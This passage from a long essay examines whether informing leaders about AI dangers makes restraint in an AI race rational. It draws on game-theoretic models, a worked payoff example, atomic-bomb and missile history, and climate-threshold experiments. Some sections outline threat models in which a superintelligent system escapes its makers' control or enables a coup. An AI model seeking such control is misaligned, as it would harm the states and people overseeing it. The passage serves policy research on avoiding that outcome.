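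The rules of the game may explain more. Each team has its own conditions for victory, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is another's loss. Players in such a game have a reason to cheat however well they understand the danger, so their behaviour cannot show whether real governments face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game.

The facilitators believe that playing the game can greatly change what people think about AI. They report that players took the possibility of drastic change seriously, became humbler about their plans, and saw other actors' motives more clearly. The facilitators describe these as their impressions and say that a separate study will measure the effects with surveys and interviews. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and the same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper.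 The groups that booked games included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and universities, but the paper's breakdown has no category for governments. The games are therefore very weak evidence about how ministers would respond to playing.

Running the games also made the facilitators doubt the deficit model. They concluded that changing how governments and AI developers behave takes "more than just providing information", and that their incentives have to change.

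### Whether an agreement follows

None of these studies measured whether informing officials led to an international agreement. The Paris experiment came closest, since many of its participants were negotiating one at the time. Before they saw the forecasts, the median policymaker put the chance of keeping warming below 2°C at 8%, yet the conference produced an agreement to hold warming "well below 2°C". Officials can evidently endorse a goal they do not expect to reach, so changing their forecasts does not necessarily change what they sign.

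The experiment could not have detected an effect on the agreement in any case. Every participant saw the forecasts, and only the format varied, so there was no uninformed group for comparison. The researchers also assigned the formats to individuals rather than countries. Because an agreement depends on all its parties, researchers would have to brief some sets of rival governments and leave others uninformed. The experiment on mayors was possible because Brazil has 5,570 municipalities, but a similar test on nuclear weapons would be hard because only nine states have them.

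Researchers could still test a smaller step. They could brief officials from two rival countries on the same technology, then ask each group what limits it would accept if the other side accepted them too, and what it thinks the other side now believes. The answers would show whether a briefing makes officials more willing to hold back or more eager to get ahead, and whether it makes each side more confident that the other understands the danger.

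## Whether understanding the danger makes restraint rational

A briefing that changes what a leader believes will change his policy only if the new beliefs give him a reason to act differently. Several writers on AI argue that the danger of the most powerful systems gives him such a reason, even if he cares only about his own country. Their argument has three premises:

1. The technology may harm the state that builds it as well as that state's rivals.
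2. Leaders who understand this count the harm as a cost to their own country.
3. If the cost is high enough, holding back serves each state's own interest, at least while its rival holds back too.

Katzke and Futerman contrast this reasoning with that of the physicist Arthur Compton. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, Compton thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending the human race. A government that puts its own independence first would not make that choice, but the argument from self-interest does not depend on it doing so.

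### Dangers to the state that wins the race

According to Katzke and Futerman, supporters of racing to build superintelligence assume that it would let its first owner overpower every other state, including those with nuclear weapons, and that rival governments know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions must also accept three dangers, but they do not defend the assumptions themselves.

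One danger is war. A rival that expects to end up at America's mercy has reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the United States builds superintelligence. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not have grasped what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely because the work would need enormous data centres. Or its rivals might think they could win, but the race would then be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

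Another danger is losing control of the system. A system that can defeat the great powers' armed forces can also defeat the state that made it. Katzke and Futerman add that only very rapid progress is likely to produce a decisive lead, because slower progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Rapid progress also leaves engineers little time to work out how to control the system.

The remaining danger is to the winner's own political order. Whoever controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over the country's courts, legislature and army as well as over foreign enemies, which would make a coup much easier. This is a weaker reason for restraint than war or loss of control, because the leader who decides whether to race may expect to control the system.

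The argument works only against people who expect a decisive advantage. A leader who expects AI to bring a large but temporary lead has less to fear from all three dangers and still has something to gain by racing.

### A worked example

It is possible to calculate how bad a catastrophe must be to make restraint rational. The following hypothetical example is not from any of the papers. Two equally capable states each choose to race or to pause. Pausing means developing the technology slowly enough to make it safe, so a state that pauses may still win. Each state values a safe win at 1, a loss at 0 and a catastrophe at −*C*. Each state that races adds an independent 15% risk of catastrophe. If no catastrophe occurs, a state that races alone wins, and if both states make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning.

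The expected payoffs are:

- If both pause, each state expects 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- If only one races, it expects 0.85 − 0.15*C*, and the state that pauses expects −0.15*C*.
- If both race, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. Each state wins half the time, so it expects 0.36125 − 0.2775*C*.

If the rival pauses, racing is better when 0.85 − 0.15*C* is greater than 0.5, which means *C* is below 0.35 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.33. If the rival races, racing is better when 0.36125 − 0.2775*C* is greater than −0.15*C*, which means *C* is below 0.36125 ÷ 0.1275, or about 2.83.

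When *C* is below 2.33, racing is therefore dominant (better whatever the rival does), and the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 2.33 and 2.83, they are in a trust game. Above 2.83, pausing is dominant. The table gives one value of *C* from each range.

| Expected payoff to a state | *C* = 1 | *C* = 2.6 | *C* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
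| It pauses while its rival races | −0.15 | −0.39 | −0.60 |
| Both race | 0.08 | −0.36 | −0.75 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Pausing is dominant |

Learning more about the danger changes a leader's best choice only if it moves his estimate of *C* past one of the two thresholds. If his estimate rises from 0.5 to 2, he is much more frightened but should still race. At 2.6 he should pause if he thinks his rival is at least 43% likely to pause. At 4 he should pause whatever he believes about his rival, so he needs to understand only the effects and the stakes. Two states whose leaders both put *C* that high could hold back without a treaty, inspections or any insight into each other's thinking.

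*C* measures how much worse a catastrophe is than losing, on a scale where winning is one point better than losing. A leader who thinks losing to his rival would be as bad as a catastrophe has a *C* of zero, however well he understands the danger. The American government that Katzke and Futerman imagine has a *C* of zero because it considers Chinese superiority and loss of control equally bad.

They still expect a trust game in general, because they assume that states want security more than supremacy. In the worked example, one state ends up ahead even after a joint pause. If both states instead gave up the technology, neither would dominate the other. A leader who values that outcome at 0.9 gains nothing by racing alone, even if his *C* is zero, because racing alone brings him at most 0.85. A leader's goals in the competition can therefore matter as much as his understanding of the danger.

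### Other models of the race

Roussel and colleagues use a more elaborate model in which one state may be ahead of the other. They also give racing a 15% risk, and they treat a pause as completely safe. Depending on the cost of losing control and the size of the lead, the two states find themselves in one of four "strategic worlds":

| World | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | The cost of catastrophe is very high |
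| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | The cost is high, but so is the fear of a racing rival |
| Subversion | The state ahead pauses and the state behind races | The lead is large and the cost is moderate |
| Preemption | Both race | The cost is low, especially if the states are level |

Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and luck plays only a small part in who wins. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, both states race if *C* is below about 1.6, and pausing is dominant only if *C* is above about 8.9. The trust game covers the values in between, a much wider range than in the worked example. The range is wider because only the winner's precautions count in Roussel and colleagues' model, so a state that stays out reduces the danger only if it wins anyway. In the worked example, a second racer raises the chance of catastrophe from 15% to almost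 28%, so a state can reduce the danger by staying out.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar assumption, which implies that a state should always race if its rival is racing, unless catastrophe is certain. But the post also gives a reason for restraint when neither side is racing. A state that considers breaking the pause then has to weigh the value of winning (*W*) only against the harm from a catastrophe (*D*), and it should keep the pause if the chance of catastrophe is above *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, any chance above 10% is enough. The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose, because fear of losing is a reason to race only if the rival might race.

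A state that is far behind needs a stronger reason to hold back. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, with the same settings as before, a state that would win 95% of the time if both sides paused should pause even if it considers a catastrophe no worse than losing. Its rival should keep racing unless *C* exceeds about 3.9. Two leaders who share the same accurate view of the danger can therefore make opposite choices.

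Roussel and colleagues also find that confidence in the technology encourages racing. If luck plays a larger part in who wins, rushing helps less. Doubling their measure of uncertainty shrinks the trust range to between about 0.8 and 2.2, so pausing becomes dominant at a much lower cost. A leader who learns that the technology will certainly work, and that effort will decide who gets it, may become more eager to race.

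These models allow each state a single choice. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and once the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits permanently. A firm can race at full speed or pace itself, which means advancing no faster than safety research. What the firms do depends on the hazard, the rate at which racing exposes them to disaster:

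- At a low hazard, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing from a level start is not.
- At a middling hazard, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- At a high hazard, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, the middle region runs from a hazard of 0.5 to 1, and the actual hazard is 0.9. By their formulas, each firm gets 0.40, relative to its initial profits, if both pace from a level start, and about 0.34 if both race. But a leading firm whose rival always races gets 0.3448 by racing too and only 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. As in the trust game, both firms may still race and end up worse off, even though they know the hazard exactly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest only in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

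In the model, leaders also have a reason to understand the danger early. Capabilities that are already ahead of safety research remain dangerous during a pause. If safety is far enough behind, the leading firm keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of risk with no growth in profits. A leader who recognises the danger only at that stage may find that restraint is no longer in his interest.

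### Where the risk figures come from

The first objection is that nobody has measured the risks in these models. Roussel and colleagues chose their 15% by judgement, from a range of estimates in surveys of AI researchers. They report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, and that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster that severe. In an older survey, researchers put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%.

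The surveys are also a poor match for the model, which uses the difference in risk between racing and pausing. An expert who estimates a 15% chance of disaster from superintelligence is not necessarily claiming that a pause would reduce it to zero. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. That is a reason to examine the choice of figures closely, though it does not make the mathematics wrong.

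In the worked example, lowering the risk from each racer from 15% to 5% raises the two thresholds to 9 and 9.5, while raising it to 30% lowers them to about 0.67 and 1.17. A leader with a *C* of 5 should race if he believes the 5% figure and pause if he believes the 15% figure. If he and his rival trust different experts, they can both reason correctly and still choose differently.

Defenders can reply that even a small risk makes restraint rational if the catastrophe is bad enough. In the LessWrong post's model, a 1% chance of extinction justifies keeping a joint pause if extinction is 99 times as bad as winning is good. Katzke and Futerman accordingly take no position on how likely a loss of control is. But this reply works only if leaders give enormous weight to an unlikely disaster that they would share with everyone else.

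### Whether leaders count a shared catastrophe

A leader may accept that a catastrophe would destroy his country and still conclude that this should not affect his decision. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the strongest formal version of this objection. In Tan's model, two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do all human cognitive tasks. The winner takes nearly the whole prize, and both states suffer if the system is unsafe.

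Suppose deployment costs 1 and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the state that deploys first gains *V*. If it causes a catastrophe, each state loses *D*. The first state to deploy expects 0.8*V* − 0.2*D* − 1, and the other expects −0.2*D*. Because both payoffs include the same expected loss, 0.2*D* cancels out when a leader compares them. The leader does better by deploying first than by letting the other state do so whenever *V* is above 1.25, regardless of *D*.

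Deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize, *V*, outweighs the expected damage. That requires a *V* above 3.75 if the damage, *D*, is 10, and above 26.25 if *D* is 100. When *V* is between 1.25 and that threshold, states race although they expect to be worse off than if nobody had deployed the system. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". It is much larger when *D* is 100 than when *D* is 10, but learning that *D* is the higher figure gives a leader no new reason to wait.

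Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to refrain. In Tan's race, waiting does not protect a state, because its rival deploys an equally dangerous system.

The danger can even encourage racing if each leader thinks his own engineers are more careful. Suppose a leader gives his own system an 80% chance of being safe and his rival's 70%. He then believes that deploying first reduces the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If *D* is 10, that reduction is worth 1, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so any prize is a reason to race. The larger he believes *D* to be, the stronger his reason to race, and his rival may reason the same way.

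Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation. In their model, two countries decide once, at the same moment, whether to accelerate development at the expense of safety. They are likely to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. If the perceived risk is greater, cooperation becomes more stable, although they may still accelerate. Tan attributes the different results to timing, because the RAND model covers the decision to start racing and Tan's covers a race already under way.

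Timing matters in Tan's model because the rival will not stop. The harm of a catastrophe does not affect a state's choice only if the danger is the same whether or not that state holds back. The harm does matter if the rival would pause in response, since waiting could then prevent the catastrophe, or if two hurried projects are more dangerous than one, as in the worked example. Tan's objection therefore shows that a leader who is certain his rival will go ahead can fully understand the danger and have no use for that knowledge, but it does not refute the argument for mutual restraint. Tan's remedies change the payoffs instead of the leaders' beliefs. For example, if the loser received half the prize, neither side would gain by being first.

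A leader's interests may also differ from his country's. Roussel and colleagues concede that their model treats a nation as a single rational actor, whereas a governing party also competes to stay in power and may favour short-term policies. Fudenberg and Koh find that impatience makes racing more likely, because most of the danger from a race comes later. A president who thinks mainly about the next election is impatient in this sense. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests that an ageing leader might have a more personal motive, the hope that superintelligence would let him live almost indefinitely. The post's author replies that most government decision makers do not take this into account.

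Leaders can hold back out of self-interest. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own future profits, and they limit their pace when the hazard is high enough. But a selfish player will hold back only if the hazard is high, its horizon is long, or both.

### Understanding also raises the prize

Learning how powerful a technology is can lead a leader to see both the danger and the prize as larger. In the worked example, his best choice depends only on the ratio between them. If he comes to believe that a catastrophe would be twice as bad and a win twice as valuable, his best choice stays the same. If his estimate of the prize grows faster than his estimate of the danger, accurate information makes him more likely to race.

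Two early documents on the atomic bomb had this effect. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard. It warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and pointed out Germany's interest in uranium. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in response. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum explaining to the British government that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235.

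Frisch and Peierls warned in their memorandum that the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians and that the wind would spread its radiation. But they saw no effective defence except the threat to retaliate with the same weapon, so they recommended starting work on one. The British committee that followed up the memorandum concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and its findings helped persuade the American government to commit to a full programme. Fear of a German bomb, which proved exaggerated, was a strong motive in both countries. The American programme was far advanced by 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Roosevelt and Churchill to prepare for international control.

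This history shows that informing leaders about a terrible weapon does not reliably make them want restraint. It is weaker evidence against the argument from self-interest, because that argument's first premise did not hold in this case. Neither document described a weapon likely to destroy the country that built it, and Germany was not a viable partner for an agreement because it was at war with Britain. Compton's worry about the atmosphere did concern a danger to the builder, but physicists calculated that the chance was small. According to the LessWrong post, if the chance had been high enough, the decision to build the bomb would have been a trust game.

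Katzke and Futerman reply that superintelligence differs from the bomb because the prize and the danger have the same source. A more decisive advantage gives rivals more reason to attack and makes losing control worse. This does not settle the matter, because the choice stays the same if the prize and the catastrophe grow in proportion. Their stronger point is that a decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, which makes losing control more likely as well as worse. In the worked example, a leader who considers a catastrophe five times as bad as a win is good should race if each racer brings a 5% risk. If he learns that the speed of the race raises the risk to 15%, he should pause, even if the prize and the catastrophe have both doubled.

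Leaders can also overestimate the gains from winning an AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as part of an American belief that a race is already under way. The paper also reports doubts about how much the winner would gain. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If the sceptics are right, a better-informed leader would have less reason to race. When states are evenly matched in Roussel and colleagues' model, reducing the winner's advantage by 30% lowers the cost at which a joint pause becomes stable from about 1.6 to 0.8. A leader could reach that threshold by learning that victory is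 worth less than he thought, without becoming more afraid of the technology.

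## What rivals know about each other

In the worked example, each leader knew how his rival weighs a catastrophe. Real leaders have to guess, and a wrong guess can cause a race even when both sides understand the danger.

In that example, a leader should race if *C*, how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing, is below 2.33 and pause if it is above 2.83. In between, he should do whatever he expects his rival to do.

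Suppose both leaders put *C* at 2.5. Each expects 0.50 if both pause and 0.475 from racing alone, so neither would gain by breaking a joint pause. Now suppose each wrongly believes that the other puts *C* at 1. A leader who puts *C* at 1 races whatever the other does, so each expects the other to race. If the rival races, a leader gets −0.33 by racing and −0.375 by pausing. Both therefore race and end up with −0.33, although they agree about the danger and would both have preferred a joint pause.

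Telling each leader the other's true estimate might not solve the problem. Suppose each learns that the other puts *C* at 2.5, but thinks his rival still mistakes his estimate for 1. Each then expects his rival to race out of fear of him, so both race. This is why common knowledge matters in a trust game. However, a leader does not need to be certain that his rival will pause. At a *C* of 2.5, he should pause if he thinks his rival is at least 63% likely to do so.

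Roussel and colleagues give both states in their model the same *C*. They leave the case where states hold different beliefs about it for future work.

### Persuading only one side

Suppose one leader puts *C* at 4 and the other puts it at 1. The alarmed leader pauses and the other races, even if each knows exactly what the other thinks. The alarmed leader's country has no chance of winning, while its rival has an 85% chance of a safe win.

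Persuading only one leader still reduces the danger in this example. If both leaders had put *C* at 1, both states would have raced and the risk of catastrophe would have been almost 28%. With only one state racing, it is 15%. But the persuaded country gives up a 36% chance of a safe win, which its leader would have to explain at home.

If advisers raise one leader's *C* from 1 to only 2.5, he still races because he knows his rival will. If they raise it to 4, he will pause, and his rival then only has to reach 2.5 and know that he will pause. Both leaders can hold back without being equally frightened, but the less frightened one has to know how frightened the other is.

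*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines a similar doubt in a race between two firms. Each firm can stop developing its technology at any time but cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. Each firm also fears that the other may be a type that never stops, much like a leader who will race no matter what he hears.

In their numerical example, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm and racing until disaster is worth about 1.2, in units of current profit. Suppose news that one firm has stopped takes two units of time on average to reach the other. By their formulas, two rational firms race until disaster if each thinks the other is less than about 9% likely to be rational. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop together at once or race until disaster. Above 17%, it is worth stopping first in the hope that the other will follow, and the chance that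 two rational firms race until disaster shrinks as each becomes more confident that the other is rational. These thresholds are low because racing is so harmful in the example. Where racing is less harmful, a firm needs more confidence that the other is rational before it will stop.

### Knowing how far a rival has got

Leaders may be uncertain about each other's progress as well as each other's view of the danger, and learning about progress can have quite different effects. Albert Einstein, whose letter had urged Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb seriously, later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build one, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". The mistake he described was about Germany's prospects rather than the weapon itself.

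*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that more information about a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous. In the paper's model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

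A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Every team understands all of this, so the model varies only what teams know about capability. With two teams, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Teams know nobody's capability, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
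|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row of the table. A team that skimps on safety makes a disaster more likely only if it wins. A team that knows it is weak will rarely win, so it has little to lose by skimping, while a team that does not know whether it is weak or strong has more to lose and takes more care. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were in roughly this position in 2013, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

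A government cannot choose to be unaware of its own capability, so comparing the last two columns is more useful. When each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from weak winners, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. If teams also know each other's capability, the danger comes from close contests, because the leader cuts safety to stay ahead of a rival just behind it. As *μ* rises, close contests become rarer, but pairs of weak teams become rarer still. Disclosure therefore tends to be more dangerous when capability matters a lot or enmity is high, but it is safer in the third row, where both are fairly low.

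### When disclosure calms a race

In this model the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck and applies the model to states developing dangerous military technologies. It calls a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 55% of the time when the paper's measure of decisiveness is 2, and 88% of the time when it is 20.

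The effect of disclosure therefore depends on the gap it reveals. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, because the one behind sees little point in taking risks to catch up, but they cut corners to get ahead when they discover they are close.

Decisiveness determines which effect is stronger. Disclosure makes the race more dangerous if small leads decide it, at least between bitter rivals, and safer if luck plays a large part, because then even close rivals gain little by skimping on safety. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, disclosure goes from making the race safer to making it more dangerous at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. That threshold depends on the simulation's settings, and nobody knows how to measure decisiveness in a real race.

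Races probably become more decisive as they go on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well how long the work would take and was spending heavily to speed it up. If this pattern is typical, disclosure is most likely to help early in a race and most likely to do harm near the end, when leaders most want to know where their rival stands.

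The model also complicates the case where only one leader is persuaded of the danger. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how much they mind a disaster, a careful state takes fewer precautions when facing a careless rival than when facing another careful one. In the worked example, the alarmed leader could only race or pause, and he paused. If he can choose how much safety to give up, an unpersuaded rival may lead him to give up some.

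Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **States know each other's capabilities** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |
| **States do not know them** | South Africa's secret nuclear programme: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |

In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in the missile race and would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to catch up, but by 1961 it had learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles, compared with about 40 of its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly shared the truth. But the United States kept building after it discovered its lead and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so learning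 that it is far ahead does not necessarily make a state slow down.

The other cases are also open to doubt. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race, but it is a stretch to call the gap between it and the superpowers small. Most states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty had reasons to forgo nuclear weapons besides being far behind, including the technology they received in return. The cases show that the two effects are plausible but are too few and too different to test the model.

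### Seeing whether a rival has sped up

Secrecy looks much worse once states can respond to each other. In one version of the pacing model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm sees its rival's work only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks the pace can therefore run at full speed unseen until the lag has passed. Its rival then races too, but both now move at the same speed, so the rival never catches up. A longer lag lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead, which makes cheating more tempting.

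How much the lag matters depends on the hazard of racing. If the hazard is low, the firms cannot sustain pacing even with a very short lag, and if it is high, they can sustain it with any lag. In the middle range, they can sustain it only if the lag is below some maximum. With the earlier illustration's settings but a constant hazard of 0.6, near the bottom of that range, the maximum is about 0.09 time units in the model. At 0.9, near the top, it is about 0.61. Leaders who know the danger is greater can therefore sustain pacing while seeing less of what their rivals are doing.

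The firms would gain by agreeing to reveal their internal progress early, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside each company. The case for this is probably stronger than in the model, where hidden work is harmless until a firm deploys it. If a system can cause a disaster while it is still in the laboratory, a lag in disclosure also hides the danger.

### Why the models disagree

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses its level of safety only once. Neither side can punish a rival for cutting corners or reward it for holding back, so information can only help a side to compete. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms choose repeatedly, and each can make its restraint depend on the other's. Information then allows a firm to credibly promise that it will hold back for as long as its rival does.

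The models also differ in what rivals learn about each other. In the one-off models, states learn how strong their rival is, but because that strength is fixed, they can't tell from it whether the rival is behaving well. In the repeated model, the firms know they start level and later learn whether the other has sped up. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that information would play a different role if states could reach agreements and respond to each other's conduct. Armstrong and colleagues likewise warn that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs.

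The results are therefore compatible. Before any agreement, two close rivals who publish their positions may frighten each other into going faster. Once they have agreed to hold back, each needs to see what the other is doing. In practice it is hard to reveal what a laboratory is doing without revealing how far it has got, since an inspector who checks that it has not sped up will learn both.

Faster monitoring does not always help, even when sides can respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms may plan to stop on the same day, but each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If confirmation is slow, waiting for it is dangerous, so both stop as planned. If it is fairly fast, waiting carries little risk, so both wait and neither stops. If it is very fast, a firm can safely stop first, because a rational rival will soon see and follow.

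In the numerical example, suppose each firm thinks the other is about 8% likely to be rational. They can stop together if the average delay is above roughly 2.3 units of time, and stopping first becomes worthwhile if it is below about 0.56. Between those figures, they race to disaster. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse for rivals who barely trust each other. The effect depends on neither firm being able to restart after it stops, which means a firm loses a lot by stopping too early. States that can resume a programme have less reason to wait for proof.

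### Showing a rival that one understands

A leader learns very little when a rival says he wants restraint, because a rival who means to race has every reason to say the same thing. In the worked example, a leader with a *C* of 1 expects 0.08 if both sides race and 0.70 if he races alone, so he would like his rival to believe that he is terrified of the technology and about to pause. A leader with a *C* of 2.5 who is racing only out of fear would make the same claim, because he also does better if his rival pauses.

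At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so", and report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed. These are the preferences of players in a trust game. Both men stated them in public, so each knows that the other has heard him. But Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, and an executive who intended to keep racing could have given the same answers without giving anything up.

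A signal is more convincing if a bluffer would lose more by sending it than he would gain. Suppose a leader can make a sacrifice before the two sides choose, and his rival will pause if he makes it and race if he does not. A bluffer with a *C* of 1 gains about 0.62 by winning the rival's trust and then racing. An honest leader with a *C* of 2.5 gains about 0.83, the difference between a joint pause and a joint race. A sacrifice of between 0.62 and 0.83 is therefore worth making for the honest leader but not for the bluffer. This is a very large sacrifice, more than half the difference between a safe win and a loss.

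A state can show that it intends to pause while giving up much less if the sacrifice hurts mainly those who intend to race. A state that dismantles the plant it would need for a crash programme loses little if it was going to pause anyway, but a bluffer loses the means to race. Letting in a rival's observers works the same way because it makes it harder for a bluffer to surprise the other side, though the observers may also learn military secrets.

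Sharing evidence of the danger can also help, because the rival's own scientists can check it instead of taking a foreign leader's word. But even if the evidence proves that the danger is real, it doesn't show how the leader who shares it weighs that danger against losing.

States can prove their strength to rivals more easily than their restraint. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, he hoped that the United States would give up the race and accept Soviet demands, but the Americans could not check his claim and built faster. In the same month the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which anyone with the right equipment could track. The launch proved what Soviet rockets could do but gave the Americans no reason to hold back, and they launched their own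 satellite four months later.

No single demonstration can prove that a state is not racing, because it could be working elsewhere or start again tomorrow. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm's decision to stop matters because it is permanent. A state shows its rival much less by announcing a pause it could end within a week than by giving up something it would need years to rebuild.

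## Uncertainty about the danger itself

Rivals who trust each other completely may still not know how much restraint would prevent a disaster. A leader who knows everything scientists can tell him about a hazard may still be unsure how much damage it would do, what would trigger it, or whether his country would suffer more than others. Research can reduce all of these uncertainties, but whether that helps states agree depends on which one it reduces.

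Economists have studied the problem mainly through climate change, because the climate may have tipping points, such as a level of warming beyond which an ice sheet collapses. Much of the theory comes from Scott Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. If countries know where a catastrophic threshold lies, they are in something like a trust game, in which each will do its share if it expects the others to. If they don't know, they may be in a prisoner's dilemma, even though they all want to avoid the catastrophe.

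### An experiment with a hidden threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this theory on 400 students in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend and €20 in reserve. Players could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, which represented cheap and expensive ways of cutting emissions. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, regardless of who bought it. If the group bought too few chips, a catastrophe cost each player €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount. Everyone saw the pledges, but nobody had to keep them.

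Eighteen of the 20 groups that knew they needed 150 chips avoided the catastrophe. The other 20 groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and none of them avoided it.

Barrett and Dannenberg also made the size of the loss uncertain for some groups. This had no significant effect, which fits the theory. A player who is equally likely to lose €10 or €20 expects to lose €15, so he has about as much reason to prevent the catastrophe as a player who is sure of losing €15. Similarly, a leader in the earlier worked example can decide whether to race using his average estimate of *C*, the cost of a catastrophe, without knowing the exact figure.

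### What one more chip is worth

Suppose the threshold is somewhere between 100 and 200 chips and a group has already bought 150. One more chip raises its chance of avoiding the catastrophe by one percentage point. Each player stands to lose €15, so this is worth €0.15 to each of them, and every chip also pays each player €0.05. The buyer spends €1 and gets back €0.20. The other nine players also get €0.20 each, so the group gets back €2 for the €1 spent, but the buyer is €0.80 worse off.

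When the threshold is uncertain, all ten players are sure to avoid the catastrophe if they buy 20 chips each, and each finishes with €30. A player who buys only his ten cheap chips while the others buy 20 expects to finish with €38, and the others expect €28. If everyone buys only the cheap chips, the catastrophe is almost certain and each finishes with €20. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma. When the threshold is known to be 150, a player who buys ten chips while the others buy 15 saves €5 but brings the €15 loss on himself and everyone else, so he finishes with €22.25 instead of €32.50.

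Misunderstanding the rules probably does not explain the failures, because the students answered control questions and played five practice rounds before the game that counted. When they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, they most often proposed a target of 200, the best total for the group, but the average group bought only 77. Just 18% of players bought as many chips as they had pledged, compared with 98% when the threshold was known.

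### How narrow the range has to be

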